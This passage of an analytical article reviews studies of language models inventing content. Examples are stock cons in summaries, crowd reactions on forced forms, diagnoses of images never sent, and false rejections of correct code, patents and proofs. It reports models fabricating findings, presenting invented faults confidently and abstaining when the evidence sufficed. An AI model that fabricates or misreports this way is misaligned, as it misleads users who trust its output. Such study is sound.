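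They then read more than 700 bullet points alongside the documents and sorted the errors into four types, which could overlap:

- **Pedantic:** correct but uninformative, such as a paraphrase of the subtopic or a closing "takeaway".
- **Instruction inconsistency:** off the subtopic, redundant or otherwise contrary to the request.
- **Context inconsistency:** a distortion of what the documents contain, such as one person's opinion presented as a general claim.
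- **Fabrication:** unsupported or contradicted by the documents.

In the news summaries, fabrication accounted for no more than 9% of any model's errors, and for some models the researchers found none. When models were asked simply to summarise a subtopic, pedantic claims accounted for 52% to 79% of each model's errors. Most of the errors counted as hallucinations in the headline figures were therefore generic or off-topic rather than invented.

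Among stock criticisms, "May not suit everyone" would count as pedantic and "battery life could be better" as fabrication. If models fill gaps in a list of cons as they filled these summaries, users should see many empty remarks and fewer made-up faults. That inference is shaky because the researchers' hand analysis covered subtopics that the documents did discuss, so a model always had something true to write. A model that has to produce a drawback from favourable reviews has no such material.

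In another version of the request, the researchers asked for only the points that at least two documents shared, which would exclude a complaint like the one about the headband, made by only one reviewer. The summaries became shorter, but the rate of hallucinated content rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. In the news summaries, between 59% and 67% of the errors were points that the documents did not share. The models were evidently poor at checking how many sources supported a point, which a phrase such as "users complain" requires.

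#### Length and padding

Some of the weak material looks like padding. Bullet points near the end of a summary were generally more likely to be wrong than earlier ones, apart from the first few, which often contained broad opening remarks. Keeping only the first five bullet points improved the balance between correct and incorrect content more than the researchers' other filters did, but only slightly. The filters reduced hallucinated content by at most 7 percentage points and relevant content by up to 6.

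The prompt could also encourage padding. In early trials, the researchers set a limit of 300 words, more than the relevant facts required. Most models wrote towards the limit, producing summaries up to 200 words longer than the facts themselves. When the researchers asked for a "concise and clear" summary instead, the summaries shrank by 50 to 150 words. The researchers suspected that the longer summaries contained more hallucinations but did not report a test of this. Still, the result makes it plausible that a model asked for five drawbacks would list five, even if the reviews contained fewer.

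### When a summary changes the sentiment

A summary can also mislead by keeping the complaints and dropping the praise, even if every claim in it is supported. Alessa, Somane and colleagues at the University of California San Diego measured this kind of change in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025). They had six models, most of them small, summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews, one text at a time. GPT-4o mini then labelled each text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative.

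The labels differed in 26.42% of cases. The university's press release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, reports this as 26.5% of reviews, but the average also includes interviews. The six models' results average about 22% for product reviews and 30% for interviews.

Some of these changes were probably labelling errors. In replies to their peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues reported that GPT-4o mini's ratings agreed with customers' star ratings for 92% of a sample of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, the labels would differ in about 15% of pairs even if no summary had changed the sentiment. Three of the six models scored between 14.5% and 16% on product reviews. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a review and its summary share much of their content, so labelling errors should cause fewer differences than this,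 but they could still account for a substantial part of the result.

#### Which way the summaries moved

The researchers' breakdown does not support the press release's suggestion that summaries generally make reviews sound more positive. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the direction of each change for four of the models. The table adds up the changes for product reviews.

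| Model | Became more negative | Became more positive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Three models moved towards the negative about as often as towards the positive. Phi-3 mini moved towards the negative more than twice as often as towards the positive. For every model, the most common single change was from positive to neutral.

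The summary of a favourable review could shift from positive to neutral because the model added stock cons or because it merely toned down the enthusiasm, and the measure can't distinguish the two. In one published example, a review of a tablet was labelled neutral and its summary negative. Every complaint in the summary, from the lack of storage to the battery drain, was in the review. The model had invented nothing, but it had left out much of the praise.

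The impression of a positive bias comes mainly from a second experiment, on buying decisions. Alessa and colleagues showed participants either original reviews or summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. Participants favoured buying in about 84% of decisions after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading an original review. This is good evidence that a change in sentiment can affect decisions, but it doesn't show how often summaries become more positive, because the researchers chose only summaries that had.

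#### The 60% hallucination figure

Accounts of the study also report that the models hallucinated 60% of the time, but they disagree about what this means. The figure comes from a separate test that involved no summaries. Alessa and colleagues gave models short descriptions of news events from after their training data ended, along with negated versions, and asked whether each was true. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly attributes the figure to questions about the product reviews.

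The published paper's figure of 60.33% appears to be the average rate at which three small models called real news false. In the earlier version's results, Llama 3 8B wrongly rejected 25% of the true descriptions, Llama 3.2 3B rejected 65% and Phi-3 mini rejected 91%, which average to 60.33%. Phi-3 mini also correctly rejected 98% of the negated descriptions, so it was answering "false" by default to almost everything. These rejection rates don't measure how often a model invents criticism of a product.

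#### A pull towards the typical review

According to *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on AI summaries of hotel reviews, however, the summaries were more positive than the reviews on average. The difference was largest for hotels with low ratings and for hotels with few reviews.

Together with the electronics results, this could mean that models pull summaries towards a typical review, making bad hotels sound better and excellent gadgets sound more ordinary. A model that relied on its prior would do this, especially where there were few reviews to outweigh it. A simpler possible explanation is random labelling error, which would produce some of the same pattern because it can only move the most positive labels down and the most negative labels up. Marking the individual claims in those summaries would show whether the models had added criticism, removed praise or done neither.

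## Experiments that take the evidence away

Checking a summary against its source takes judgement, because a document can support a point without stating it. Some researchers avoid most of that work by removing the evidence before they ask the question. They strip the replies from a social-media post, for example, or ask about an X-ray without attaching one. The right answer is then "nothing there", so any specific answer is unsupported.

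A model that never answered would get a perfect score on such a test, so good versions include control items, which ask the same question with the evidence left in.

### One question in three formats

Usman used this design in PhantomFill to test whether the format of an answer affects how often models invent its content. Thirteen models received the same document and the same question at three levels:

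- Free prose: the model answers in two to four sentences.
- Form with a way out: every field accepts "insufficient evidence" or an empty value.
- Form with required fields: every field needs a value, and the fixed lists of options have no entry for "unknown".

The documents were 40 social-media posts without the text of their replies and 20 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. On the forms, software counted any concrete value in an unanswerable field as an invention. Another language model judged the prose answers, and a second judge from a different model family agreed with it 93% of the time.

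Take one of the tickets. It records the length of the call, the customer's plan, a high priority and three earlier contacts. In place of the customer's words, it has only the note "call audio not transcribed". The required form asks for the customer's mood, the main complaints and a representative quote. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 handled the 20 tickets like this:

- In prose, it invented nothing.
- On the form with a way out, it again invented nothing.
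- On the form with required fields, it gave every customer a mood, such as "frustrated". It invented complaints on 3 tickets and quotes on none, writing "no quote available" instead.

A response counted as invented if even one field was, so GPT-5.5's rate on the required form was 100%. But its rate was only 15% for the list of complaints, which is the closest thing in this experiment to a list of cons. GPT-5.5 could write a disclaimer in a text field, but it had to choose the mood from a fixed list. The mood was also the easiest field to guess, since a customer who has already made contact three times about a high-priority problem probably is frustrated. The paper's abstract describes GPT-5.5 as quoting customers it never heard, which doesn't match these results.

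For the control, Usman put the transcripts back, and GPT-5.5 and three Claude models filled in every required field correctly on all 20 tickets. Without the transcripts, the Claude models invented nothing at any level. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 replied in prose, refusing to fill in the required form, and Opus 4.8 returned a form it designed itself, with the status "insufficient_data". Since the same models completed the required form when they had the transcripts, general caution can't explain the refusals.

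#### Inventing a crowd's reaction

The models did much worse on the posts. One post shows 12,400 likes and 870 replies but none of the replies' text, and the model has to describe how people reacted. The control version includes three replies that all express a similar reaction. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model invented a reaction when the replies were missing. Each percentage is based on at least 40 trials.

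| Model | Free prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
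| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 2B (each) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Haiku's 0% and Opus's 13% on the required form come mostly from refusals. Haiku refused all 40 times and Opus refused 39 of 53 times. Refusing is honest, but software that needs a completed form would treat a refusal as a crash.

Usman concludes that the form itself causes the fabrication. This is convincing for GPT-5.5, whose fabrication rate rose from 2% to 100% when only the format changed. The conclusion fits most of the other models poorly, because eleven of the thirteen invented a reaction in more than half of their prose answers, where there was no form to fill in. Sonnet did so slightly more often in prose than in the form.

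The 100% figures should also be read with caution. Any sentiment a model picks on the required form counts as invented, so it can score well only by breaking the format or going against the form's intent. GPT-5.5 reported that opinion was "mixed", which may have been the nearest available option to "don't know". The 12,400 likes are also some evidence that people approved. Neither point explains why GPT-5.5 attributed three themes to replies it had never seen.

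Sonnet invented a crowd's reaction in 90% of trials on the required form but never invented a customer's complaint. Usman suggests that safety training discourages attributing invented statements to one person but not generalising about a crowd, but concedes that the ticket form made the invention more obvious by asking for a verbatim quote. If the suggestion is right, safety training would not discourage invented criticism in product reviews such as "users complain that the headband pinches", which is a claim about a crowd.

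#### Offering a way out, and forbidding guesses

The option not to report a reaction worked well for GPT-5.5 and Opus, but the nine open models still invented one in 60% to 100% of trials. Similarly, the models in Belem and colleagues' study often did not use the wording available to them for reporting that a subtopic was absent.

To address the possible objection that the models hadn't registered the option, Usman ran five of the open models with software that blocks any token that would break the form. The models could not refuse in prose, and "insufficient evidence" was always a legal choice. Across about 200 trials, they never chose it for the sentiment and never left the themes or the quoted reaction empty, but they chose it 12 times for how controversial the post was. Usman takes this as a sign that the models use the option only where it has no downside. Twelve answers from two models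 are weak support for that conclusion, but the result does rule out the possibility that the option was unavailable.

In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment reduced how often they invented criticism in prose from 39% to 4%. On the required form, the instruction made no difference for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. Phi-4's rate fell from 100% to 0% because it left every field empty. These figures are rough, with only ten trials per model, but the difference between 100% and 0% is too large to be noise.

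The most likely explanation, which Usman also gives, is that developers train models to treat following a format as a strict rule and abstaining as only a preference. The experiment doesn't test this directly, but it does show that a model's size is a poor predictor of whether it will fill in the form. Haiku and Opus mostly refused to fill in the required form for posts, while Sonnet, which is between them in size, filled it in. For shopping sites, the practical risk is a template with a compulsory "cons" field, particularly if the field is a menu of standard faults.

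### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to pictures. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them to leading models with no image attached. They call an answer a mirage if it describes the missing image without expressing uncertainty.

All the leading models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. The descriptions were specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

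The researchers then added a type of instruction common in evaluations, telling the model to base its statements on "the visual evidence in the data". There was no visual evidence, but most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction implies that there is an image, just as "list the drawbacks" implies that there are drawbacks. The companies' own chat interfaces did better than the models accessed directly, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the request removed the advantage.

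These rates depend on GPT-5's judgments. It counted a response as a mirage if the response neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. This is much easier than deciding whether a source supports a claim, but GPT-5 could still make mistakes. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave the same judging instructions to a weaker model and compared its decisions with human labels. Only about 48% of the responses it flagged were mirages by the human standard. Their test included wrong images as well as blank ones, and wrong images are harder to judge, so the error in the original study is probably smaller. Its exact percentages are still less reliable than the counts from Usman's forms.

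Ahmed and colleagues also found that instructing Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 45% to 90%. That format leaves the model little room to say that there is no image.

#### Why ignoring the image costs so little

When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six image benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The models could evidently predict many of the answers from the questions alone.

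Ahmed and colleagues work out what this does to training. Call the question Q, the image V and the answer A. The best possible model that uses the image has an average training loss (its penalty for poor predictions) of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the model has seen both. The best possible model that ignores the image has a loss of H(A | Q). The cost of ignoring the image is the difference:

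H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Ignoring the image raises a model's average loss by the amount of information about the answer that the image adds to the question. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the answers are evenly split, ignoring the image adds 1 bit of loss per question. If 90% of the answers are "yes", it adds about 0.47 bits, so training pushes the model less than half as strongly towards using the image.

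By the same reasoning, if lists of headphone cons look much alike whatever the reviews contain, a model can predict the list almost as well without using the reviews. The formula describes ideal models, so it shows how weak the training pressure to use the reviews can be, but it doesn't show what any particular model learned.

If every training question comes with its image, the loss never measures how the model answers without one. Developers can include training questions with missing images, but otherwise the model has to rely on what it learned from questions with images.

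### Why the invented diagnoses leaned towards disease

Asadi and colleagues looked more closely at what Gemini 3 Pro invented. They told it that one image was attached, asked it to describe "my" chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, pathology slide or skin mole, and requested a final diagnosis. They ran each of the five requests 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases combined were much more common than either. They included heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers that need urgent attention.

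This is a close relative of stock criticism, since the model had no evidence and reported that something was wrong. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Published texts about scans mostly concern scans that show something.
- The diseases really are common among people who have these scans.
- A request for a "final diagnosis" suggests that there is something to diagnose.

Ahmed and colleagues favour the published texts as the explanation. They argue that images get into training collections because they are noteworthy, so a model that fills in a missing image will fill in a noteworthy one. This fits the lean towards disease, but they assume that models fill in missing images and don't test it.

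Disease rates alone can't explain the results for moles. Even if one photographed mole in a hundred were a melanoma, a model whose answers matched how common each condition is would give "melanoma" about twice in 200 runs, too rarely to be among its usual answers. But doctors usually take a tissue sample because they already suspect a disease, so a guess of "carcinoma" is less strange for a pathology slide.

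Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using a form in which the diagnosis could be left empty. Given no information about the patient, the models showed little bias towards disease. Claude never gave a diagnosis. Gemini gave one in about 6% of chest X-ray runs, usually "normal". GPT-5.4 gave one in 19% of runs about a mole, usually that it was harmless. The low bias could be due to the newer models or to the option of leaving the diagnosis empty.

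Adding a patient's age, sex and race changed Claude's answers. When the request began "I am a 65-year-old white man", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs. Vohra notes that melanoma is more common in older white men and concludes that the experiment can't separate a bias in the training text from knowledge of true disease rates. Disease rates could explain the direction of the change, but its size is harder to square with them, because far fewer than 94% of such men's moles are melanomas. Changing "skin mole" to "skin lesion" also made Claude refuse all 100 times, which looks like a reaction to wording.

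*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) counted medical abbreviations in training text and in medical records, and found that the frequencies need not match. It didn't count diagnoses, so it shows only that the two sources can differ. A direct test would take a model with public training data and compare its invented diagnoses with the captions in that data and with hospital records for the same kind of scan. On present evidence, the way people write about scans explains the invented diagnoses better than disease rates do, and the request probably adds to the effect.

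A model's default answer can invent a fault or hide a real one, depending on the model and the question. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), researchers masked the skin lesion in 200 images, and the model still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, defaulting to one kind of skin cancer. But in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) found two models that answered "no" to all 864 questions about whether an X-ray showed a collapsed lung, although half of the X-rays did show one. The models listed the signs of a collapsed lung and denied each of them in fluent detail.

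#### Admitting it in prose and diagnosing anyway

Vohra's forms had separate fields for reasoning and diagnosis. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma responses, Claude wrote in the reasoning field that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. Someone who read only the reasoning would count these as honest answers, while software that read only the diagnosis field would record a cancer.

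This complicates the idea that models invent content because they fail to notice that the evidence is missing. In these responses, the model wrote that the image was missing and still completed the field. The equivalent in a product summary would be noting that the reviews are all favourable and then writing "Cons: battery life".

### Telling the model to guess

Asadi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without their images, under two conditions. In one, they didn't mention that the image was missing. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and its reason.

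Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when the model was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 academic subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2. The researchers suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as though it has an image, but not when it guesses openly. A simpler possibility is that the word "guess" made the model work less carefully.

The comparison measured correct answers, so it doesn't show how much openness about the missing image reduces invented descriptions. It is still relevant to the scoring argument, because if pretending to see an image scores higher than admitting there isn't one, developers who choose models by these benchmarks will unintentionally favour models that pretend.

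Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Mirage Probes* that mirages come in two forms. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text without representing an image. In the other, it builds a false image internally and describes that. If they are right, the same invented complaint about a battery could also have more than one cause.

### Faults in the style of the planted ones

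The models in these experiments filled gaps with typical content, but in *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the invented content was typical only of the test. They planted three faults in each of 150 academic papers: a spelling mistake, a reversed claim (such as "robust" changed to "fragile") and an absurd phrase (such as "supply chain" changed to "dolphin choir"). They then asked Gemini 3 Pro to find the faults in 60 of the papers.

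| Papers supplied | Planted faults | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 2, one at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 10, in batches of 3 and 7 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 48, in six batches of 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the last group, the model reported no difficulty and returned tables of faults with page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons. The faults included a "telepathic squirrel", a "quantum-powered toaster" and a "disco-dancing warehouse", none of which appeared in any of the papers.

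Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to overload, but batch size is a doubtful explanation. The batches of 8 were barely larger than the batch of 7, in which the model had found 15 of 21 faults. The researchers supplied every paper as a web link and acknowledge that the model may have failed to open some of them. That would fit the results better, and it would mean the test had removed the evidence by accident. The model reported "disco dance" where the researchers had planted "volcano dance", which suggests it had partial access. The cause remains uncertain because the test used only one model and one run.

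Published complaints about supply-chain papers don't mention telepathic squirrels, so the model can't have learned to invent such faults from ordinary reviews. It must have picked up the style from the task. The request, as well as training, can therefore influence which faults a model lists. A user who asks "is the battery weak, like all the others?" may be supplying the stock criticism in the question.

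A simple text search would have caught these inventions, because each was a claim that a particular phrase appeared in a particular paper.

### What permission to abstain achieves

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested the simplest remedy, telling the model that it may abstain. The test used 100 general-knowledge questions and left the space for supporting text empty. Without the instruction, none of the three models abstained. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62 questions.

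The 0% starting point makes the improvement look larger than it was. Only a response that began with the word "ABSTAIN" counted as an abstention, and a model that hadn't been told to use that word had little reason to. Many of the questions also have well-known answers, so a correct reply from memory counted as a hallucination. In a companion test of 50 questions, most of which came with some text, GPT-4o abstained on half without any instruction, when it should have abstained on 40. With the instruction, it invented no answers, but it abstained on one of the ten questions it could have answered.

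These models are old (GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024), and a result of 100% on an empty page is weak evidence about how models handle a document full of related material. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, gave newer models a harder test. They removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and told the models to abstain if no remaining option was valid. Gemini 3 Flash still chose a wrong option 9.9% of the time, GPT-5 11.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7%. All three had answered at least 96% of the original questions correctly, so they could usually have worked out that the right answer was missing.

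The wording of the permission mattered far more than the size of the penalty. When the request mentioned only the penalty for errors, Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option 31% of the time on questions it had reliably answered before. Telling it that there might be no valid option cut this to 9%. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference, which agrees with Moon's results for smaller models. This suggests that, in a request for a list of cons, "the reviews may contain no complaints" will work better than "do not make anything up".

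In *EviBench*, Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the shopper's request. They asked ten models 3,182 questions about products sold on livestreams, after removing some of the images, speech and text or making them contradict each other. The models answered by filling in a form that had a field for abstaining. The table shows how often six of the models abstained when they should have, and how often they abstained when they should have answered.

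| Model | Abstained when the evidence was inadequate | Abstained when the evidence was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 22.6% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 15.9% | 26.2% |

Of the 668 questions that called for abstention, 426 involved contradictions, and most of those were also missing some evidence. The other 242 resembled the shopper's case, with evidence missing but no contradictions. GPT-5.5 went wrong on 20 of the 668. Even if all 20 were among the 242, it would have abstained on 92% of those. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage, since the researchers used both to write the questions and reference answers before people checked them.

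The best models' more common error on this test, then, was abstaining when they had enough evidence to answer. GPT-5.5 declined to answer about one in six questions that the evidence settled. The two Qwen models used the abstain field more often when they had enough evidence than when they didn't.

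## Experiments that ask for faults in correct work

Looking for faults in correct work is harder than noticing missing evidence, because all the material is present and the right answer is that nothing needs fixing. A model that objects anyway may have invented a fault because the request seemed to call for one, or it may have tried to check the work and made a mistake. A mistake in checking is not stock criticism, so these experiments are most useful when researchers can tell which of the two happened.

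### Programs that work

Programs make good test material because people can run them to see whether they work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired a correct solution with a faulty one for each of more than 700 small programming tasks from three standard collections. Five models, which could not run the code, read a task description and one of the programs and judged whether the program did what the description required. The pairing matters because a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score if it saw only faulty programs.

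The researchers made the request in three ways:

- **Verdict only:** answer yes or no.
- **Verdict and explanation:** answer yes or no, then explain briefly why the program does or doesn't meet the requirement.
- **Verdict, explanation and fix:** answer yes or no and, if the answer is no, explain the fault and correct the code.

The table shows how often each model rejected a correct program from HumanEval, one of the three collections.

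| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

On MBPP, the largest collection, GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. GPT-4o does no hidden reasoning before it answers, and every version of the request asked for the verdict first, so writing the explanation can't have caused the false rejections. The request for an explanation and a fix must have changed the verdict itself.

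False rejections rose for all five models on all three collections between the shortest request and the fullest, but not at every step. Asking for an explanation reduced Mistral's false rejections on every collection, and asking for a fix as well reduced Llama's.

Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. When Jin and Chen reused the fullest request to test a remedy, Gemini rejected 25.0% of the correct HumanEval programs, which eliminates its earlier increase, and Claude rejected 46.0%. GPT-4o rejected 70.7%, close to its earlier figure.

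A few of the rejections may also have been defensible, since a short description can reasonably be read in more than one way. But the descriptions were the same under all three requests, so ambiguity can't explain why GPT-4o rejected nearly three times as many programs under one request as under another.

#### What this means for 100 programs

Half of the programs in the experiment were faulty, so a rejection looks more trustworthy than it would be in most real projects. Suppose instead that a developer submits 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, and that GPT-4o performs as it did on HumanEval.

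| | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs rejected, out of 10 | 9.8 | 10 |
| Correct programs rejected, out of 90 | 23.6 | 65.9 |
| Total rejections | 33.3 | 75.9 |
| Share of rejections that are deserved | 29% | 13% |

The fuller request produces about 76 rejections, 10 of them deserved. Compared with the yes-or-no question, it catches one more faulty program in every four batches and adds about 42 false alarms to each batch. That could still be worthwhile for software that controls a pacemaker, but for most code it would waste a lot of checking.

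#### The reasons the models gave

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations of false rejections by their main complaint:

- 48.2% claimed broadly that the logic was wrong or that a step was missing, often without giving an input on which the program would fail.
- 14.1% invented a requirement.
- 13.2% claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to".
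- 11.7% misread the description.

Complaints about style or speed were rare.

"The logic is incomplete" is a stock criticism like "battery life could be better", because it could apply to any program. The boundary complaints also seem to come from a prior, since boundary mistakes are common in real code, and Jin and Chen suggest that models may treat a common mistake as if it were a proven one. Misreading the description, however, is a failure to check properly. A vague complaint about logic could be one too, if the model could not follow the code and reported this as a fault in the code.

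Stock reasons also appeared when the rejection was correct. For the faulty HumanEval programs that GPT-4o rejected under the fullest request, its explanation matched the symptom 98.2% of the time but the type of fault only 59.1% of the time. Matching the symptom is a weak test, because "it gives the wrong output" is true of most bugs. A model can therefore get credit for finding a bug by giving a reason that would fit almost any faulty program.

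Running the code removes many false rejections. Jin and Chen tested both the original program and the model's proposed fix, and overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed. GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval fell from 70.7% to 23.2%, while the share of faulty programs it accepted rose from 0% to 1.8%. Part of the improvement was guaranteed, because the checks included the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs pass. Still, asking for a fix and running it is a practical way to expose an unfounded objection.

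### Patent applications that deserved to be granted

A model's verdict on a patent application can be compared with the human examiner's recorded decision, although it can't be tested by running code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PatRe*, collected the histories of 480 recent US patent applications and asked ten models to write the examiner's decisions. An examiner either allows an application or rejects it on stated legal grounds. Human examiners allowed the application in 44.6% of the 1,075 decisions collected.

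The models often rejected applications that the examiner had allowed, and invented conflicts with earlier inventions to justify the rejections. Llama 3.3 70B did worst. Given the relevant earlier patents, it matched the examiner's decision only 9.7% of the time, while allowing every application would have scored about 45%. Even if all its correct decisions were allowances, it allowed only about 22% of the applications that the examiner had allowed. GPT-5 mini matched the examiner 50.0% of the time, not much better than allowing everything.

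Some of the instructions discouraged rejection and others encouraged it. They told the model not to assume a rejection merely because it was playing an examiner, and to leave out any heading it didn't need. But they also described first decisions as generally "Non-Final", which is a type of rejection, and the permitted headings covered five kinds of objection but not approval. This is a mild version of the required forms in Usman's experiment, since a model could approve an application but had to depart from the outline's main purpose to do so.

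Wang and colleagues also measured how often the models fabricated each main legal objection and how often they missed one the examiner had raised.

| Objection | Times examiners raised it | Fabricated | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invention is obvious | 415 | 47.6% | 7.6% |
| The application is unclear or poorly described | 230 | 60.0% | 19.9% |
| The invention is not new | 202 | 47.5% | 40.3% |
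| The subject can't be patented | 55 | 72.8% | 48.8% |

These rates may include applications that deserved rejection as well as those that deserved a grant. The denominator of the fabrication rates is also unclear. If they are shares of the objections the models raised, a high rate for the rarest objection is unsurprising, because an objection that seldom applies will usually be wrong when a model raises it freely.

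The missed objections show a clearer pattern. The more often examiners raised an objection, the less often the models missed it. This would happen if the models raised common objections whether or not they applied, but it could also happen because common objections are easier to learn.

One published example is a clear case of stock criticism. A model received only the claims from a patent application for an extendable support leg. Claims are the numbered statements of what the patent would cover. The model rejected them because "the specification" gave too little detail about how the parts fitted together. The specification is the full technical description, which the model hadn't received. In the example of a later round, the output lists claims 1 to 12 as cancelled, then rejects claims 1 to 10 in the same words as before.

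These results are weaker evidence than those from the programs, because an examiner's decision is a professional judgement and another examiner might have decided differently. Also, none of the ten models was a leading one by late 2026. But reasonable disagreement between examiners can't explain a complaint about a document that the model never saw.

### A saved note that asks for tougher feedback

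Recent models do much better when the request is neutral. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave 40 short arguments with sound reasoning to five Claude models, including Fable 5. They asked only for brief comments on an argument the user had written. No model asserted a flaw in more than 4% of cases.

The researchers then repeated the requests with a note in the model's memory. Many chatbots now save notes about a user and load them into later conversations. In an earlier conversation, a user had described a setback, such as a failed exam, and blamed it on feedback that missed errors. The model wrote a note about that conversation, and the software loaded it before the new request. The rate of false criticism rose to 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. It rose only slightly for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

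One of the arguments proposed a business strategy that would serve existing and new customers together. Without a note, Opus 4.7 praised it for rejecting a false choice between the two. With a note from a student who wanted strict grading, it called the same move a straw man, saying that nobody had proposed such a choice. It asserted a flaw with all ten notes, but in none of the ten replies without a note.

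The 4% rate without a note probably misses some stock criticism. Another Claude model judged the replies and counted only definite claims of faulty reasoning as false criticism. In the business example, the reply without a note still listed weaknesses, starting with vague evidence. The judge did not count that reply, although stock criticism often takes this milder form.

A different note, from a user who wanted blunt criticism of their arguments, affected how Sonnet 4.6 graded a mathematical proof that human graders had given full marks. Sonnet 4.6 marked it down with six of the ten notes and never without a note. The proof concerned the number of perfect powers (such as 8 or 9) up to a given size, and it didn't state a lower bound for that number. The model called this omission a serious gap when it had the note, but otherwise supplied the bound itself by observing that every square is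 a perfect power. The omission was real, but it didn't affect the proof's final contradiction. Since the model could evidently fill the gap, the note seems to have changed how the model judged it.

Notes could also make the models too lenient. After a conversation in which a user asked for kindness, Opus 4.7 missed the error in 21.8% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 15.6%. The solutions were the same in both conditions, so the change came from what the note implied about the user's wishes.

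Between 90% and 100% of each model's notes from users who wanted rigour contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work. A model that follows such a rule is trying to do what the user asked, so it would be a little unfair to call every harsh reply a malfunction. But reporting errors that aren't there doesn't help a user who wants to hear about every error.

### When an objection spoils a correct answer

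An invented fault does the most harm when someone acts on it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) studied this with 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution. After a rejection, Gemini received the criticism and could revise its answer once.

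Three models took turns as the reviewer: Gemini itself, OpenAI's mid-sized gpt-oss-20b, and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected, out of 48 | Correct answers rejected, out of 52 | Correct answers spoiled | Final number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
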